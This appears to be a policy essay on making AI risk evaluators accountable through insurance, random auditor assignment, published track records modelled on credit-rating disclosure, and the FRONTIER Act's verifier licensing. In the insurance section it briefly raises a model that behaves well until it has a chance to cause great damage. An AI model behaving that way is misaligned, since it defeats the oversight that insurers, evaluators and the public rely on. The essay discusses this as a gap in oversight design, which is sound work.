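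Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that ending payment by the rated company would remove a credit agency's reason to be lenient without giving it a reason to be accurate. This seems right, since an auditor with a flat fee and guaranteed work gains little from a difficult investigation. The Gujarat trial addressed this by adding repeat measurements and an accuracy bonus. Expertise is a further problem, since only a few organisations may be able to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client.

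The Federation's four main recommendations cover oversight, accreditation, funding and assignment, but not the collection of outcome data. A clearinghouse would be well placed to collect it, because it would hold every rating it had commissioned, including those that developers would not want to publicize. If it assigned auditors at random, it could also tell strict auditors from lenient ones. Suppose two auditors each receive a random 30 of 60 products, and one rates 15 products High while the other rates only 5. The two groups of products should be about equally dangerous on average, so most of the gap probably comes from the auditors. The clearinghouse could then use later incidents to judge which auditor sorted its products better, and give that auditor more work. Auditors would then have a financial reason to rate accurately, even if nobody sued them.

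### Mandatory insurance

Weil would require the leading developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess a developer's risks, or hire an independent evaluator to do it, and would pay when the developer's systems harmed someone. It would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low and lose the client if it charged too much. It could also require safety improvements as a condition of continued cover. The government would decide how much cover developers need and check that insurers can pay, but wouldn't have to judge which models are safe.

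Of the three proposals, this one penalizes mistakes most directly, and it replaces a vague tier with a number. If an insurer charges $12 million a year for $1 billion of cover and keeps $2 million for expenses and profit, it expects about $10 million in claims, which could mean a 1% chance of paying the full amount. Over many policies and years, the claims will show whether such prices were right.

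Developers would still choose and pay the insurer, and would take the lowest of several quotes. As in the shopping example, the most favourable of three honest estimates is usually too favourable. But an insurer has to pay for its own error, so it has a reason to add a margin to its quote when competing with others. Weil accepts that this works only if insurers hold enough capital and developers bear part of each loss themselves.

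Weil argues that insurers can price a risk with no history, which critics doubt. He points out that they covered satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much loss data, by charging more where they were unsure. These cases show that insurers will sell such policies, but not that their early prices were accurate. To keep up with the technology, insurers would renew policies every year and reassess a developer after a major change, such as training a new frontier model.

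Claims would be a useful but incomplete record of outcomes. They include only harms for which someone can be held liable, so they would mostly leave out harm such as that from a hiring tool that slightly disadvantages thousands of women. The policies would cover whole developers, so researchers couldn't use the claims to check the tiers of individual products unless insurers recorded the product and version involved. Insurers might also keep their data private, though Weil would require them to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Weil models the scheme on the IIHS, but the best check of its crash-test ratings used government data, not insurance claims.

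The greatest weakness is that no insurer can pay for the worst losses. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $20 billion can't lose more than that, so the catastrophe adds only $20 million a year to its expected costs. If the developer becomes careless and the chance doubles, society's expected loss rises by $1 billion, but the premium needs to rise by only about $20 million. Weil acknowledges this problem and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

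For these losses, Weil suggests direct public oversight, government backstops, and a rule that makes all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses, so that developers would pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happened. Weil adds that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, also make disasters less likely. That is plausible for escapes and break-ins, but less convincing for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do great damage, because such a model would lead to few claims and its developer would pay a low premium.

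## Rules that would make evaluators publish their record

Flat fees, random assignment and insurance work better if outsiders can see how a rater's past judgements turned out. The United States and the European Union both require credit rating agencies to publish that record. Nobody who rates AI appears to have a similar duty, and the main American proposals for licensing AI verifiers would impose only part of one.

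### What credit agencies have to publish

A credit rating agency that registers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission files the *Application for Registration as a Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO)* (2024) and certifies it again every year. Exhibit 1 contains the agency's performance statistics. S&P Global Ratings, for example, reports transition and default rates separately for each class of rating, such as insurers, companies and government securities.

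The agencies follow a common sample table. Egan-Jones' *Exhibit 1 Credit Ratings Performance Statistics* (2025) contains transition tables for one, three and ten years, with separate columns for debts that were paid off and for ratings withdrawn for other reasons. Japan Credit Rating Agency's *Credit ratings performance measurement statistics* (2025) has the same layout, so a reader can compare the two agencies.

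In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the SEC to make rating agencies disclose their records so that investors could judge the ratings' accuracy and compare agencies. Because the reporting periods are fixed, an agency can't report only the years in which its ratings did best. It also can't hide failing borrowers by withdrawing their ratings, since withdrawals have their own column. But the format can't make up for a lack of data. In Egan-Jones' first table, the AAA row has one issuer and the AA row has four, so each AA issuer accounts for 25% of its row.

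Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), American credit rating agencies must also publish the history of each rating, including the original rating, every later upgrade or downgrade, any default, and any withdrawal. Outsiders can use these histories to build cohorts from any start date, check the agency's arithmetic, and spot late downgrades that a table starting on 1 January may not show.

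The European Union goes further and takes the calculation away from the agencies. They send their data to a central repository, CEREP. ESMA says the repository calculates the statistics "in an exactly specified manner" and publishes them. European regulators approved CEREP in 2009 to make agencies easier to compare. It opened in February 2012 with data on 15 agencies, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Makes Available Data On Credit Ratings' Past Performances* (2012). Users can choose the agency, type of borrower, region and period, and ESMA adds new figures every six months. ESMA upgraded the repository in July 2023, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA upgrades rating data repository and publishes latest data on CRA* (2023).

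ESMA (2015) says the repository is meant to provide transparency and protect investors, but it is much harder to show that publishing these figures has made ratings more accurate. The figures have helped outsiders. Mandel's table of mortgage-bond defaults, for example, relied on the agencies' mandatory disclosures, although it came long after investors had lost money. Small agencies can also use the record to compete with large ones. CI Ratings' *Higher Ratings Show Lower Default Rates and Greater Stability* advertises the agency's accuracy ratio (another name for the Gini ratio) and directs readers to CEREP.

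Herpfer and Maturana found that credit rating agencies still delayed downgrades for their most profitable clients after 2008. Disclosure evidently didn't end favouritism, although it may have reduced it. A few late downgrades make little difference to a published table that covers thousands of borrowers.

### A disclosure table for AI evaluators

An AI evaluator could publish a similar table, with one row for each tier and start date. Here is one row, set out vertically, with invented numbers.

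| Column | Hypothetical entry | Equivalent in credit ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier and start date | Low, 1 January 2027 | Starting grade |
| Products in the cohort | 20, of which 17 have public tiers and 3 have unpublished ones | Number of ratings at the start |
| Harm | A suicide attempt or death to which the chatbot contributed; definition fixed on 1 December 2026 | Default |
| Follow-up | Incidents in 2027 that came to light by the end of 2028 | One, three or ten years |
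| Exposure | 60 million conversations, from developers' logs for 12 products and estimates for 8 | None |
| Incidents | 6, involving 3 products | Share in default |
| Rate per million conversations | 0.10 (95% range 0.04 to 0.22, if incidents are independent) | None |
| Position at the end of 2027 | 13 Low, 3 Moderate, 1 High, 1 rating withdrawn, 2 products off the market | Moves between grades, and withdrawals |
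| Changes of method | Longer test conversations from June 2027; these would have moved 2 of the 20 to Moderate in January | None |

The row for withdrawn ratings prevents the most obvious abuse, which is withdrawing a bad rating to keep it out of the record. Suppose the evaluator withdrew the Low rating of a product with 5 million conversations in May, shortly before a newspaper reported four suicide attempts linked to it. If the evaluator left that product out, the tier would have 2 incidents in 55 million conversations, or 0.04 per million, and would look nearly three times as safe as it was.

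An evaluator could rate 40 products privately, wait a year, and publish only the warnings that had come true. Developers that shop for ratings could hide the bad ones in the same way. Evaluators could include unpublished tiers in their totals without naming the products, provided that they had given a dated list of those tiers to a third party at the start. That would keep a developer's results confidential while still counting every product rated.

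The record needs a column for changes of method because a tier can keep its name while its meaning changes, as happens with AILuminate's grades when the reference system improves. If the evaluator re-rates some old versions with the new method, readers can tell whether the products changed or the standard did.

The evaluator should also publish a history file like the one American credit agencies publish, listing the product, version, tier and date of every rating and change. Outsiders could then recalculate the table using their own definition of harm. For the table, the European arrangement seems better than the American one, because AI evaluators have to make far more choices than credit agencies. If each evaluator calculated its own rate, one might count conversations and another users, and nobody could compare the rates.

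Evaluators can reasonably be required to keep a record now, even though evaluation methods are immature. Dating a tier and saving the version number requires no new science, and nobody can reconstruct a reliable list years later. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, writes that third-party audits and comparable transparency reports rely on methods that don't exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want. These problems are a good reason not to penalise evaluators for a poor record yet.

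### What the FRONTIER Act would require of verifiers

The original July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. This requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

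The bill judges verifiers partly by what happens later. A new under secretary of commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the acceptable level. The verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer hadn't made the fix.

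This is a stronger sanction than credit agencies face for a bad Gini ratio, but it doesn't test outcomes in the usual sense. The bill defines risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could fail that standard without hurting anyone, and a disaster could follow from a risk the verifier reasonably judged small. Since disasters on this scale may never happen while a verifier is operating, the under secretary would mostly be replacing one expert judgement with another.

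The exception also rewards excessive warnings. A verifier that lists 50 weaknesses in every report, each with a recommended fix, will probably have described whatever goes wrong. It would keep its licence even though its reports would not help anyone tell dangerous models from safe ones. A published record would expose this, because readers could see how often the weaknesses it listed had caused no problems. Licensing matters especially under this bill because injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct.

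Other provisions would produce useful material. A verifier that no longer stood by an earlier favourable finding would have to report this within seven days, much as a credit agency announces a downgrade. Developers would publish redacted copies of the regular reports, and developers and verifiers would both keep the full versions for at least five years. The under secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings. These would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but they would check the assessment rather than the forecast.

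Outsiders would still lack the incident data they need to check the ratings. The under secretary would release only yearly totals, sent to Congress and the President, and nothing about incidents that could identify a model. The bill also doesn't ask for data on exposure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the state of the verification market and the verifiers' independence, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Requiring it to examine the verifiers' accuracy as well would be a simple amendment.

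A determined regulator might not need a new rule to make evaluators publish their record. Applicants for a licence must submit a plan that sets out their metrics and methods, and the under secretary may set minimum requirements for assessments. Those requirements could include a prediction, fixed in advance, of something common enough to count, such as unauthorised actions per 100,000 runs of an AI agent. A verifier that then failed to publish its results would be breaking its own plan, and a serious enough breach is a separate ground for losing the licence.

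Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which supports independent verification, praised the bill in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. He wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill's original text gives the government a way to hold verifiers accountable, but it doesn't give developers, insurers or the public the figures they would need to choose the more accurate one. Without those figures, verifiers would have to compete on something else, such as price or leniency.

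### Where the proposals stand

As of early December 2026, none of the federal bills had become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | Who would assess | Status in early December 2026 | Would later outcomes count against the assessor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Licensed verifiers | Introduced in July; in committee | Partly, through loss of licence |
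| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed verifiers | Put forward in November | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed verifiers | Introduced | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Discussion draft | No private licence to lose |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Independent auditors | Research proposal | It has no legal force |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the original bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with sponsors from both parties. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of the revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revised bill. Its comparison of the three bills doesn't mention any requirement for verifiers to publish a track record.

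The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would no longer choose their own evaluators, but the evaluators could still be wrong. A government that blocks one model and approves another is also sorting models by risk, and it should publish how the approved models later behaved.

States may have more room for their own schemes than they did in the summer. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new third-party auditing and verification duties on developers, but all three bills now leave stronger state laws in place. California's SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and Connecticut has its pilot of licensed verifiers. It isn't clear how far either scheme had got by December 2026, or how either would treat a verifier whose approved models later caused harm. Neither appears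 to have produced a record the public could check.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits of developers' claims and practices, but a record of correct audits wouldn't validate risk tiers.

A duty on licensed verifiers would also miss most of today's published tiers, because Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and MLCommons don't verify developers for the government. Parents would learn nothing from any of these bills about how accurate those tiers are. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools was also apparently too narrow to change what employers did. Nonprofits that rate products could adopt the disclosure table voluntarily, and schools that rely on their tiers could ask for it.

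The need is more immediate for auditors of frontier models. Hashim and colleagues report that SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors date and keep their judgements from their first report onward, someone can check those judgements in 2028.

### Access to real conversations

The exposure entry is the only one an evaluator can't fill in alone. It requires the number of conversations for each version of a product, broken down by topic and age group. Measuring misbehaviour as well as use also requires some way of examining what the model wrote.

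Developers have good reasons not to hand over conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing their names doesn't always hide who they are. Business customers may have contracts that keep their data private. Competitors could also learn from usage figures which products are growing and in which markets.

The FRONTIER Act would let the verifier work inside the company. The verifier could see unredacted records and systems where it reasonably needed them for its assessment, subject to narrow confidentiality rules. It would have to describe any serious limits on its access in its report. This would suit a few licensed organisations, but a charity that rates 50 chatbots can't put staff inside every company.

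The developer could instead run the evaluator's measurement itself, which would cost less. Before the period begins, the evaluator fixes the definition of a failure, the rule for sampling conversations and the instructions for an open-weight grading model. The developer then runs the test on its own servers and releases only totals. OpenAI's deployment simulation shows that a developer can grade hundreds of thousands of real conversations without the data leaving the company. Unlike in OpenAI's simulation, an outsider would write the test and receive the result whether or not the developer liked it.

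The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to run the package honestly, but it can test this by planting conversations. Suppose it opens ordinary accounts and produces 50 conversations in which the chatbot clearly fails. The developer runs the measurement, finds 1,200 failures in 40 million conversations, and publishes a code that would reveal any later change to its list of flagged conversations. The evaluator then reveals which conversations it planted. If the list contains only 40 of the 50, the measurement probably misses about a fifth of failures, and the corrected rate is 37.5 per million instead of 30. The true share missed may be higher, because planted failures are likely to be more obvious than natural ones.

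Small totals can also identify people. A report of one suicide attempt by a 13-year-old user of a little-known app in March could identify the child. Statistical agencies often add random noise to such figures. Noise of about three cases in either direction would barely affect a count of 1,200 bad replies, but it would make a count of four suicide attempts useless. For severe harms, it is better to combine counts across products and publish a single figure for each tier and year.

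Combining products also helps protect trade secrets, unless one chatbot accounts for most of the use in its tier. In that case, a central body could hold the exact number of conversations and publish only a range, such as 50 to 100 million. The rate would then be uncertain by a factor of two, which is precise enough to distinguish tiers whose rates differ tenfold but not by 30%.

None of these methods identifies the injuries themselves. A log can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but usually not what the person did afterwards. Matching conversations with hospital records would show this, but few users would accept the loss of privacy. The evaluator could instead ask the developer to invite a random sample of users to a confidential survey about what happened next. The survey would miss people who had died, and those who were badly harmed might be the least likely to reply, so evaluators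 would still have to learn about the most serious cases from families, courts and coroners.
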